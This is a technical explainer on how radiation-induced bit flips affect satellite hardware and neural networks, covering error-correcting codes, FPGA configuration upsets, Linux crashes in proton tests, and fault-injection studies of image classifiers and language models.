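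About half of the false alarms came from instructions in which an error could do no harm, such as those that only fill time. The rest came from instructions whose results the program never used or that the processor abandoned. A processor can avoid many of these alarms by marking an instruction as possibly incorrect and waiting to see whether its result matters.

Designers of commercial processors tolerate far more interruptions than silent errors. According to Yan, a typical goal is one silent error in 1,000 years and one DUE in 10 to 25 years, which allows 40 to 100 DUEs for every silent error.

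### How parity and error-correcting codes work

The simplest check is parity. The memory stores one extra bit with each word (a group of bits that the computer reads together) to make the total number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd and the hardware reports an error, but it cannot locate the wrong bit. If two bits flip, the total stays even and the error goes undetected.

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores several parity bits for each word, and each of them covers a different set of positions. In a small Hamming code, the ancestor of the codes in most protected memories, a word has seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits and the other four hold data:

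- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail. Adding their numbers gives 5, so the hardware flips that bit back.

This arithmetic gives the wrong position when two bits flip. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, the two changes cancel in check 1, and only checks 2 and 4 fail. Their sum is 6, so the hardware flips bit 6, which was correct, and the word now has three wrong bits.

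Most protected memories therefore add one more parity bit that covers the whole word. Two flips leave the overall parity unchanged but make other checks fail, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. This combination, single-error correction with double-error detection (SECDED), takes 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data. Three flips can cause the same failed checks as a single flip elsewhere in the word. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, and the corrupted word passes every check.

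The table covers the earlier example of a memory with 100 upsets a year, but now 10 of the particles flip two bits in the same word. We assume that the computer reads these words as often as the others and that errors in them are as likely to matter.

| Protection | Silent errors | True DUEs | False DUEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| SECDED | 0 | 3 | 2 |

SECDED corrects single-bit flips, leaving only double flips, all of which it detects. The share of particles that flip several bits in one word is therefore important to measure in a beam test.

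### When error correction fails in flight

Spacecraft have lost data despite error correction. The data recorder on the Saturn probe Cassini had the expected number of upsets but a very high rate of uncorrectable errors. *In-flight observations of multiple-bit upset in DRAMs* (Swift and Guertin, 2000) traced these errors to two causes: a single particle, even a proton, often flipped several bits in the recorder's DRAM chips, and the error-correction circuitry had a design flaw.

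On the Van Allen Probes, which studied Earth's radiation belts, upsets that the hardware could correct still led to corrupted data because of a subtle defect in the hardware design, according to *Software controlled memory scrubbing for the Van Allen Probes Solid State Recorder*. Engineers reproduced the defect on the ground and sent the spacecraft new software. *Anatomy of an in-flight anomaly* reports single events that affected multiple bytes on another recorder, built from 1,440 DRAM chips. SECDED cannot repair such errors if the bytes share a word. In all three cases, the layout of the memory or the circuits around it mattered as well as the error-correcting code, so a test of the memory chip alone could have missed the problem.

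Error correction can also leave the original error in place. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a proton-beam test of a neural-network accelerator. The on-chip memory's ECC corrects the copy it sends to the processor but does not rewrite the stored word, so one upset can produce many log entries. The system logged a corrected error at the same address in nine separate batches of work, including some after a reboot. The reboot should have rewritten that part of the memory, so this cell may have been damaged or hit again.

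A bit that stays wrong uses up the code's ability to correct that word, so a second flip there becomes uncorrectable. If the 25 million weights of the earlier example are in 64-bit words with SECDED, they occupy 3.1 million words. At 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, the memory and its check bits would collect about 820 upsets in a year. The expected number of pairs in the same word is:

pairs ≈ (number of upsets)² / (2 × number of words)

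This gives 0.11 pairs after one year but 2.7 after five, because the number grows with the square of the time. Satellites can keep it close to zero by regularly rewriting the memory with corrected data, a process called scrubbing.

### Memory, registers and control logic

On small commercial boards, the external memory that holds the weights often has no ECC. The board that Memon and colleagues tested had a single 32-bit memory chip, which cannot support ECC. A flip in that chip goes unchecked and may be harmless or cause an error.

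The same memory also holds instructions. The accelerator's version of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had 568,474 16-bit constants and 101,840 nine-byte instructions. The constants took up about 1.1 megabytes and the instructions about 0.9, so an estimate based on the weights alone would miss almost half of the network's vulnerable bits. A flip in an instruction might make the accelerator skip part of a layer or send its output to the wrong address.

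On-chip memory holds data for less time than main memory. A flip in a cached copy of a weight disappears when the processor discards the copy, because the original in main memory is still correct. But if the processor has changed other data in the same block, many caches write the whole block back to main memory, including the flipped bit, which can then affect later inferences.

Pipeline registers hold numbers between one step of a calculation and the next, often for a single clock cycle. Memory ECC does not protect these numbers, because they have already left the memory. A wrong value in a register goes straight into the next calculation. Designers can add parity to registers. Yan cites a Fujitsu processor from 2003 that had parity on 80 per cent of its 200,000 latches, which left 40,000 without it.

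Many accelerators compute with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. In some of these arrays, each unit holds one weight in a register and multiplies it by many activations in turn, so a bit flip in that register can corrupt a series of results. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) studied such an accelerator with simulated faults, because signals inside the chip are hard to observe during a beam test.

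Control logic determines what happens to the data next. It includes the counters that track a layer's progress and the circuits that calculate memory addresses. A flip in a counter can leave an accelerator waiting forever. In the system that Memon and colleagues tested, the software waited for the accelerator with no time limit, so such a fault would have looked like a frozen program.

Flips in control logic tend to stop the computer and flips in data tend to be silent, but both have exceptions. For example, a wrong address may still point to memory the program is allowed to use. The accelerator then reads the wrong weights, finishes on time and reports success.

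### When a flip rewires the circuit

Many satellites run their neural networks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can define after manufacture. The bits in an FPGA's configuration memory set what each logic element does and which wires connect. In the common SRAM type of FPGA, a particle can flip these bits too.

An FPGA makes a logic gate by storing its outputs in a small table. For an AND gate with two inputs, the table contains 0, 0, 0, 1. If the second entry flips, it contains 0, 1, 0, 1, and the gate copies one of its inputs. Every calculation that uses the gate runs on the wrong circuit until something rewrites the FPGA's configuration, which reloading the network's weights does not do.

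According to the survey *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), configuration upsets are the main cause of failure in SRAM-based FPGAs exposed to radiation, because configuration bits make up the vast majority of the chip's bits. FPGAs that store their configuration in flash memory or in permanent connections called antifuses are largely immune to this problem, but their registers and data memories can still suffer upsets.

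Many configuration bits control parts of the chip that a design does not use. The design software can list the essential bits, which are those that could affect the circuit if flipped. In the accelerator that Memon and colleagues tested, 13.2 million of the 30.9 million bits (43 per cent) were essential. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) reports less than 20 per cent for a network whose weights take only two values. These shares are upper limits on the AVF of the configuration memory, since a flip in an essential bit may still leave the result unchanged. At 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, the 13.2 million essential bits would have about one upset a week.

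A configuration flip can also make a circuit slower without breaking it. If the flip connects an unused piece of wire to an active one, the extra wire takes time to charge and the signal arrives later. A small delay has no effect, but if the delay is large enough, the receiving register samples its input before the new value arrives and stores the wrong bit.

Darvishi (2026), in *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption*, looked for this effect in an FPGA placed in a neutron beam. The FPGA contained several accelerators that exchanged data with a processor over a shared on-chip network, and a second board outside the beam checked every answer. About 2.48 million transfers were correct. Of the 53 that failed, 21 never finished, 14 returned an error flag, and 18 finished normally but with wrong data. Sensors in the chip detected eight slowdowns, and four of the 18 silent errors occurred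 soon after a slowdown.

The timing is weak evidence that delays can cause silent errors. There were only eight slowdowns, and 14 of the 18 silent errors did not follow one. The sensors covered only part of the wiring, so they may have missed the delays that caused those 14 errors, or something else may have caused them.

Darvishi also deliberately flipped configuration bits in eight regions of the chip. Two regions produced silent errors, one produced a flagged error, and one stalled until a reset. Two slowed down without any wrong transfers, and two showed no effect. The result of a configuration upset therefore depends strongly on where it occurs. Upsets in the shared network are particularly harmful because they can affect every accelerator that uses it, including copies added for redundancy.

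FPGAs can scrub their configuration memory while they run, but this does not prevent every wrong result. *Never-Stopping Inference* (Vacca, Cora and Sterpone, 2026) notes that scrubbing takes milliseconds. An accelerator with a 100-megahertz clock runs 100,000 cycles in one millisecond, so it can deliver wrong answers before the repair. ECC also misses some patterns of flipped configuration bits. The scrubbing circuit is part of the FPGA, and a fault in it can lock up the chip and force a reboot.

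### How one upset crashes Linux

Many commercial computers in orbit run the Linux operating system. Its core, the kernel, manages memory, storage and devices for all other programs, so a bit flip in the kernel can stop a neural network even if the network's own data are intact.

In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) exposed three small computers to protons of 20 to 58 MeV while a test program kept the processor, memory and storage busy. None of the computers used ECC. The team recorded 133 failures and used the system logs to trace each one to the part of the kernel where it first appeared.

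| Computer | Failures | Main sources in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, 40 nm | 49 | Memory management 39%, device drivers 39% |
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus, 14 nm | 32 | File systems 56%, device drivers 34% |
| OrangeCrab, an FPGA set up as a processor, 40 nm | 52 | Memory management 67% |

On the Raspberry Pi, one crash probably began with a single flipped bit in a pointer, which is a stored memory address. The kernel keeps a linked list of the memory regions that each program uses, and every entry points to the next. Kernel addresses on this processor start with sixteen 1s. The flip changed the last of these to 0, which made the address invalid. The error had no effect until a program ended and the kernel went through that program's list to free the memory. When the kernel followed the bad pointer, the processor raised a fault. A second fault occurred while the kernel was handling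 the first, and the system stopped.

This crash was visible only because the address was impossible. A flip in one of the lower bits could have produced a valid address with the wrong contents, and the kernel might have carried on. An error in the page table, which tells the processor where each program's data are in physical memory, can also go unnoticed. On the OrangeCrab, the processor used a wrong translation from a corrupted entry until a program ended and the error was found. On the Raspberry Pi, the test program's own checks found wrong data six times. A program without such checks would have used the wrong data.

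Storage caused about 90 per cent of the failures on the i.MX. In the worst cases, the controller for the built-in flash storage locked up and did not respond when the kernel tried to reset it. The file system could no longer write its records, so it switched to read-only mode. Programs then began to crash, probably because the kernel had loaded damaged instructions from storage.

One program that crashed was systemd, which starts and manages the others. It tried to save a crash report, could not write to the storage, and froze. A reboot needed files from the same storage, so the computer could not recover by itself. This happened three times. A satellite with this computer would need a separate timer circuit that can cut the power.

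The logs show the order of events but not conclusively that one particle caused each chain. The i.MX received about 10 million protons per square centimetre every second, so two independent upsets close together in time were far more likely than in orbit. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the storage chip was in the beam, so it is unclear whether the fault began there or in the main processor chip.

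The Raspberry Pi's cross section for a Linux failure was about 3 to 7×10⁻⁹ square centimetres, so a flux of a million protons per square centimetre per day would cause a failure roughly every five to twelve months. In the earlier example, the same flux caused about two upsets a day in the network's weights. The i.MX would fail once every 2 to 14 years, but its memory was apparently outside the beam while the Raspberry Pi's was inside, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the newer chip. These figures also leave out heavy ions, and a less busy computer might fail less often.

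An operating system seems to add mainly visible failures. Memon and colleagues' accelerator paper cites a neutron test by Santini and colleagues in which Linux raised the rate of functional interrupts without a comparable change in silent errors. Removing Linux might therefore make a satellite's computer crash less often, but would not make the network's answers much more trustworthy.

### Why DUE counts are hard to compare

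The 2005 decision tree has no separate branch for a flip in an unprotected bit that crashes the program. Such a flip would count as silent data corruption (SDC) because it affects the outcome, but a crash is not silent. Researchers have handled these crashes in different ways.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a simulation study of graphics processors (GPUs), counts a DUE only when the hardware reports an internal error through a signal called a machine check exception, and counts hangs separately. *CHAOS* (2026), which presents a fault-injection tool, lists crashes and DUEs as different outcomes. *BitIR* (2026), which presents another such tool, does not use the term DUE and groups crashes, runtime errors and hangs under "failure".

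*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) uses a much broader definition of a DUE. More than 90 per cent of its DUEs came from problems such as impossible addresses, invalid register numbers and illegal instructions. In these cases the system detected a consequence of the flip, not the flip itself. Unlike a parity alarm, this kind of DUE can't be false, because the program has already failed.

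How DUE is defined can reverse a conclusion about whether most failures are silent. Suppose an experiment injects 1,000 faults, of which 850 have no effect, 60 give a wrong output, 80 cause crashes or hangs, and 10 trigger a hardware alarm. The narrow definition counts only the alarms as DUEs, so there are six silent errors for every DUE, and the system looks dangerous. The broad definition also counts crashes and hangs, so there are three DUEs for every two silent errors, and most failures seem detectable.

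Studies also differ in what they count as a silent error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* counts any difference in the final memory, while *BitIR* ignores differences within a set tolerance. For an image classifier, a flip that changes a score from 0.91 to 0.90 could be a silent error in one study and harmless in another. Memon and colleagues recorded only the class that the accelerator chose, so their test could not detect such a change.

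*Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) reports that ECC reduces silent errors but can drastically change how DUEs appear. The ratio between silent errors and DUEs measured on a GPU with ECC is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on the same GPU without it.

Before using a published ratio, an engineer should find the separate counts of hardware alarms, crashes, hangs and wrong outputs, and regroup them by whether the satellite can detect them. A hardware alarm is useful only if the flight software reads it, and the satellite needs a timer to detect a hang.

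## What a flipped bit does to a neural network's answer

A bit flip that triggers no alarm and causes no crash leaves a wrong number in the network's calculations. The size of the error depends on which bit flipped and on the number's storage format.

### The same flip in different number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives an exponent, and the remaining bits give a fraction. In the 32-bit format, float32, the exponent has 8 bits and the fraction has 23:

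value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7×10³⁸. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips, the weight changes by only about 6×10⁻⁸.

Only one of the 32 possible flips produces an enormous number. Most other exponent flips make this weight smaller, because they turn a 1 into a 0. Flipping the second exponent bit gives 2⁻⁶⁵, which is practically zero, so the network loses this weight's contribution.

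| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Correct weight | After flipping the lowest bit | After flipping the top exponent bit (or top integer bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 and 23 | 0.5 | 0.50000006 | 1.7×10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | 8 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 1.7×10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | none | 10 | 11 | −118 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that keeps the full exponent of float32 and shortens the fraction. Each weight has one top exponent bit in either format, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit in bfloat16, and the damage is just as large. But a bfloat16 network takes up half the memory and so has half as many upsets, which makes the number of top exponent bit flips per day the same in both formats.

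A float32 weight between 1 and 2 has a stored exponent of 127, or 01111111. Flipping the exponent's top bit makes it all 1s, a pattern reserved for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. A weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in the top position, so the same flip makes the weight tiny.

Many onboard networks use 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. Converting a network to this format is called quantisation, and each integer stands for a multiple of a scale factor. If the factor is 0.05, the integer 10 represents 0.5, and flipping its top bit gives −118, which represents −5.9. This is a serious error for one weight, but a single flip can't move the weight by more than 128 steps, and integers have no codes for infinity or NaN.

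### When a wrong score changes the class

Suppose the last layer of a cloud detector receives two activations and computes one score for "clear" and one for "cloudy". The network chooses the label with the higher score. The 8-bit integer weights are 10 and 4 for clear and 6 and 12 for cloudy. A picture with activations 3 and 1 scores 10×3 + 4×1 = 34 for clear and 6×3 + 12×1 = 30 for cloudy, so the network correctly labels it clear.

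The table shows how flipping different bits in the weight of 6 affects the network's answers for three pictures. Each cell gives the clear score, the cloudy score and the resulting label.

| Value of the weight | Clear picture, activations 3 and 1 | Cloudy picture, activations 1 and 3 | Cloudy picture, activations 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 34, 30: clear | 22, 42: cloudy | 8, 24: cloudy |
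| 7 (lowest bit flipped) | 34, 33: clear | 22, 43: cloudy | 8, 24: cloudy |
| 14 (bit worth 8 flipped) | 34, 54: cloudy, wrong | 22, 50: cloudy | 8, 24: cloudy |
| −122 (top bit flipped) | 34, −354: clear | 22, −86: clear, wrong | 8, 24: cloudy |

No flip changes the scores for the last picture, because the faulty weight is multiplied by zero. In the other two columns, every flip changes a score, which is silent data corruption (SDC) under a strict definition. Only two of these six cases change the label. An SDC that changes the network's decision is called a critical SDC.

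The largest error is harmless on the clear picture because it lowers a score that was already below the top score. On the first cloudy picture, the same flip causes a wrong label. Because a flipped weight can leave the label correct on one image and make it wrong on another, a test needs many images, including some with a narrow margin between the top two scores.

A fault can change a network's answer to a very different class, not just a similar one. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the group's earlier fault-injection tests of image classifiers with 1,000 classes. When a fault changed the winning class, the new winner was usually not among the five classes the network had ranked highest without the fault. In one case, a fault caused the network to classify a truck as a bird.

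### Flipped weights and flipped activations

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, but each weight contributes to only one output. A bit flip in an input activation therefore corrupts all of the layer's outputs, while a bit flip in a weight corrupts only one.

In a convolutional layer, the network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a sum at each position. These sums form a feature map, which shows where a pattern occurs. On an image of 80 by 80 pixels, each weight in the kernel contributes to about 6,400 sums, so a single flip can corrupt a whole feature map. A flipped activation in the same layer affects only the sums computed while the kernel covers it. With 3-by-3 kernels and 32 feature maps, that is 9 positions in each map, or 288 values. A flipped weight also keeps affecting later images, whereas a flipped activation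 affects only one.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared errors in activations and weights in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Without faults, the models solved an average of 42.4 per cent of a set of programming problems. They solved 40.2 per cent when one activation was flipped while the model read the question, and 38.2 per cent when one weight was flipped and stayed wrong while the model wrote its answer.

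On yes-or-no questions, by contrast, a flipped activation did more harm than a flipped weight when the fault struck as the model produced its first token, which contained the answer. Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent with a flipped activation but only to 83.1 per cent with a flipped weight. Each fault in these tests affected only one answer, but in orbit a flipped weight would also affect the answers that followed, so the results understate the relative harm of a flipped weight.

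### How layers spread or shrink an error

If an output is the sum of 288 products, a slight error in one of them makes little difference, but an error of 10³⁸ overwhelms the other 287.

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes many errors. If a fault makes a negative sum more negative, the output is still zero. If it makes a positive sum hugely negative, the output becomes zero and the network loses one feature at that position. But ReLU passes a huge positive number through unchanged.

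**Max-pooling** shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block, often 2 by 2. A small error in one of the other values disappears, but a huge positive error always becomes the block's output. Dennis and Pope, in *A Framework for Developing Robust Machine Learning Models in Harsh Environments*, cite neutron tests of graphics processors by Santos and colleagues, in which error-correcting memory reduced the number of silent errors but not the number of critical ones. Max-pooling would have masked most of the errors that the memory corrected.

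**Normalisation** keeps activations in a convenient range, and its effect on errors depends on the type. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses averages from training:

output = γ × (input − mean) / standard deviation + β

The mean, standard deviation, γ and β in batch normalization are constants during inference, so this step rescales a wrong value along with the correct ones. It can enlarge the error if the standard deviation is small.

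Layer normalisation, common in language models, calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current activations, so an enormous value inflates the standard deviation by which the layer divides. In a layer with 768 activations, the width of the small language model GPT-2, a single huge value comes out as about 28, the square root of 767, and the other 767 values come out close to zero. Layer normalisation therefore limits the size of the error but can erase the correct information in the other activations. If the arithmetic overflows, the result may be NaN.

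**Softmax** converts a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of item i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score j) over all items

Image classifiers often use the softmax function to turn their final scores into probabilities. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also use it in attention, which lets each token draw information from others. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Raising the last score from 0 to 8 increases that token's share to 99.7 per cent, so the other two contribute almost nothing. Lowering it from 0 to −8 removes only that token's 9 per cent share.

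An error in the softmax denominator changes all the attention weights by the same factor. *FT-Transformer* (2025) notes that attention still focuses on the same positions when an error leaves the weights' relative sizes intact. However, the attention layer's output may be much too large or too small.

### How one register corrupts a line of outputs

The hardware can spread an error before it reaches the next layer. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Transient Errors on Systolic Arrays* (Vacca, Azimi and Sterpone, 2023) studies a type of systolic array in which the weights stay in place while activations move right from column to column and partial sums move down from row to row. The array's results form a table with one row for each position in the image and one column for each feature map.

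If a particle flips a bit in a weight register, the errors all fall in one column of the output table, so they corrupt a stretch of one feature map. If the flip is in a register that passes activations to the right, the wrong value reaches all the remaining columns, and the errors form a row, which is one image position in many feature maps. In a 256 by 256 array, the size used in one of Google's processors, one wrong activation could corrupt up to 256 outputs. A flip in a partial sum usually corrupts just one output.

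Dennis and Pope report that in neutron tests by Santos and colleagues, faults in a graphics processor's scheduling, or in the execution of several threads at once, produced rectangular blocks of wrong values. These blocks did the most damage to image networks.

A voltage pulse in the logic can start the same process if a register captures it. Vacca and colleagues simulated a 250-picosecond pulse at each of 5,819 points in a 3-by-3 array. The pulses could reach only 128 of the array's 2,377 storage elements, but the most sensitive of these mainly received weights or input data. The pulses widened to 367 picoseconds on average as they travelled, which made capture more likely. A captured pulse did no harm if the array would not use that register's value again.

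In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) simulated flips in different groups of registers and measured how often the errors spread and how large they were. A flip can cause a much larger error in a 32-bit register than in an 8-bit one. Even 8-bit accelerators contain 32-bit registers, because the sum of many products of 8-bit numbers needs more than 8 bits. The hardware then shifts the finished sum right, rounds it and clips it to 8 bits. If the shift removes eight bits, a flip in any of them changes the output by at most one step. A flip in one of the sum's highest bits can push the output to −128 or 127, the ends of its range.

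The same group's later study, *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how often such faults changed the predicted class. In a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25 per cent of flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the sums, caused a wrong answer. Flips in the array's 8-bit registers rarely did. The accumulators have a wide range of values and hold each sum for a long time. The 32-bit registers inside the array became less sensitive as the array grew.

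### Which bits and layers matter most

For *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), one of the first detailed studies of this question, Li, Hari and colleagues simulated single bit flips in four image classifiers running on specialised hardware. Only flips in high-order bits were likely to change the predicted class, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. In a sample from one network, more than 80 per cent of the errors that greatly changed an activation also changed the predicted class.

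In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in later layers were more likely to change the predicted class. Both networks have normalisation near the start, which reduces errors from the early layers by averaging a wrong value with its neighbours. NiN, which has no normalisation, was about equally sensitive to faults in every layer.

An accelerator's buffers hold data for reuse, so the accelerator can read one wrong value many times. In the Eyeriss accelerator, some of these buffers raised the projected failure rate by more than a factor of 100.

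In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) examined one network in much more detail, a U-Net with 31 million parameters that labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, sky, vegetation and so on. They flipped 155,000 bits one at a time, 1,550 in each of 100 groups of parameters, and counted how many pixels changed class. After a preliminary round, they tested only the top 12 of each parameter's 32 bits. Flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the errors.

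Damage from a bit flip in the last layer can be quite predictable. This layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the score for each of six classes. All six biases are small, so flipping the top exponent bit makes any of them enormous. The network then assigns that class to every pixel if the bias is positive, or to none if it is negative. The team used the share of pixels in each class to calculate that such a flip should change 37 per cent of pixels on average, and measured 34 per cent when they injected the faults.

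The γ factors in batch normalisation were the most sensitive parameters in the network. Many lie between 1 and 2, where one flip produces a NaN, which then spreads through the rest of the network. Flips in biases did more harm where more of the biases were positive, because ReLU removes most errors that start in negative biases.

A U-Net condenses an image and then expands it, with shortcuts that carry results from early layers directly to late ones. Flipped bits in the weights of the condensing half did more damage than those in the expanding half, partly because the shortcuts carried the errors towards the output. The middle layers contributed so little to the result that even a huge error there usually had no effect, although a NaN still ruined the output.

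Engineers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution before they deploy a network. In this U-Net, merging removed the vulnerable γ factors and the NaNs from the middle layers, but it made many biases larger. In the first layer, 8 of 32 biases moved into the range between 1 and 2 in magnitude, where there had been none. A sensitivity test should therefore use the version of the network that will fly.

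### Pruned and quantised networks

Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99 per cent of their network's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The pruned network was more sensitive to each flip, because a random flip was more likely to hit a weight that mattered.

Pruning can still be a good choice for a satellite. At the same upset rate per bit, the pruned network has only a hundredth as many flips, so it would have more harmful flips per day only if each flip were more than 100 times as likely to do harm. The paper makes a similar comparison but estimates 5 upsets an hour for the full network in 8-bit form. Its assumed rate of 20 upsets per megabit per billion hours gives 5 per million hours. The ratio of 100 between the two networks is still correct.

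Quantising the U-Net made flips in its weights almost harmless, except in the first layer. The biases became the weak point, because the software stores them as 32-bit integers. Flips above bit 16 of a bias caused significant errors on average, and flips below bit 9 caused none. A network has far fewer biases than weights, so radiation is unlikely to hit the biases, and protecting them would take little memory.

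Comparisons in other image networks also favour formats with a narrow range. In the 2025 review, Li and colleagues report a 260-fold difference in the rate of critical errors between two 32-bit formats, one with 21 bits for range and one with 5. They call both floating-point, but the bit counts match the fixed-point formats in their tests.

The benefit of using float16 instead of float32 varies between networks. In NiN, 1.62 per cent of faults changed the predicted class with float32 and 0.28 per cent with float16. In AlexNet, the figures were 0.38 and 0.32 per cent.

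### Transformers and language models

Recent studies of language models agree that the most dangerous bit to flip is the top exponent bit. Huang and colleagues ran their models in float16 and flipped bits at chosen positions in the activations. Phi-3.5-mini answered 84 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly without faults, but only 62.8 per cent when the top exponent bit flipped. For the other positions they report at least 80.5 per cent. Their highest figure, 92.9 per cent, is above the fault-free accuracy, and they do not explain why. They rank quantised integers as the format that recovers best from flips, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

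*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* found the same pattern with flips in a graphics processor's registers, using small versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Flips in the lower 13 bits of a 32-bit register caused silent errors less than 1 per cent of the time. For the top exponent bit, the rate reached 23 per cent in GPT-2 and 24 per cent in Llama 3.2. In one example, a flip changed 0.2 to 6.8×10³⁷. Of 200 silent errors the team traced, 89 per cent came from wrong numbers and 11 per cent from wrong memory addresses.

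The studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive to faults. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, 32 in Phi-3.5-mini. Huang and colleagues found that the final three or four blocks were the most sensitive, because few layers remain after them to correct an error. But the effect was small. On school science questions, accuracy was 81.3 to 82.2 per cent with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2 to 80.4 per cent with faults in the last three.

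In the graphics-processor study, the first block of Llama 3.2-3B had the highest error rate, close to 30 per cent, and the smaller GPT-2 had vulnerable blocks near its start and end. That study flipped random register bits and counted any change in the output text, whereas Huang and colleagues flipped the same bit in the same part of each block and scored the final answer.

*GoldenTransformer* (2025) flipped only fraction bits in ten layers of GPT-2 and found a statistically significant effect in one of them. With ten layers tested, one such result could be due to chance. An engineer cannot assume from these studies that protecting the last few blocks will be enough.

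The output layer, which scores each possible next token, was the most sensitive part of every model in the graphics-processor study. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18 per cent of errors in that layer changed the text. The figure was about 3 to 6 per cent for attention and for the fully connected layers, and generally below 2 per cent for layer normalisation.

Huang and colleagues found another weak spot inside the last block. Each block expands its activations into a longer list and then compresses them. Flips in the compressing step reduced Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions to 76.8 per cent, while the expanding step was the most robust part. They suggest that expansion spreads an error thinly and compression concentrates it. This fits the data, but they inferred it from the sizes of the layers and did not test it separately.

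Bits can also flip in the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. These flips reduced accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average, but the effect differed greatly between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5 per cent with faults in layer 8 and 73.3 per cent with faults in layer 9.

The timing of a fault matters because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In one maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Faults at most of these positions had almost no effect on accuracy, but faults at two of them reduced it by up to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that such positions hold important content, such as a number used in the calculation. Faults also occasionally made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, which a reader would notice at once.

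Some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A flipped weight does nothing while its expert is idle. On the science questions, a flipped weight lowered the score of the expert version of Phi by 0.7 percentage points and that of the ordinary version by 1.4. But the expert version has 42 billion parameters against 3.8 billion, so in the same kind of memory it would have about 11 times as many upsets and would probably be worse off overall.

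A larger ordinary model is not reliably safer either. In the graphics-processor study, the larger versions of GPT-2 and Qwen3 were over 40 per cent less sensitive, part for part, than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama 3.2 was 15 per cent more sensitive.

### Are neural networks naturally fault-tolerant?

Li and colleagues say their 2017 work showed that a single flipped bit can cause a neural network to make a dangerous mistake, so networks do not necessarily tolerate faults well. Many engineers have assumed that they do, because networks spread their knowledge over millions of weights. In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues also call image networks "naturally highly resilient" and list tests in which only 0.09 to 1.6 per cent of faults changed the output.

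Both statements can be true, because redundancy among the weights makes a flip less likely to do harm but doesn't limit the damage that one flipped exponent bit can do.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) directly tests the redundancy argument. It flipped bits at random in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in every 10,000. In the worst trial, the model's perplexity rose to 6,442, meaning it predicted the next token about as well as if it were guessing among 6,442 equally likely options. The study then found single bits that could each cause a catastrophic failure, so even 8-bit weights, the safest format in the comparisons above, do not rule out such failures.

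At 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day, a satellite would need about 82 years to reach that density of flips. The individual bits are the greater concern, because a particle could hit one of them on the first day. These bits appear to be rare, but the random trials do not show how rare. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that disabled an 8-bit image classifier by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million. Radiation strikes bits at random, so it would normally take far more flips to do the same damage.

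Tolerance also depends on how confidently the network does its task. In the systolic-array study, at most 2.5 per cent of flips in the most vulnerable register made LeNet, a small image network, misclassify digits. When the researchers trained it to recognise objects in colour photographs, the figure rose to 30 per cent. Without flips, the network was 99 per cent accurate on the digits but only 71 per cent accurate on the photographs. The researchers attribute the difference in tolerance to narrower margins between the scores for each class, which let smaller errors change the result. A network's tolerance on an easy benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on difficult satellite images.

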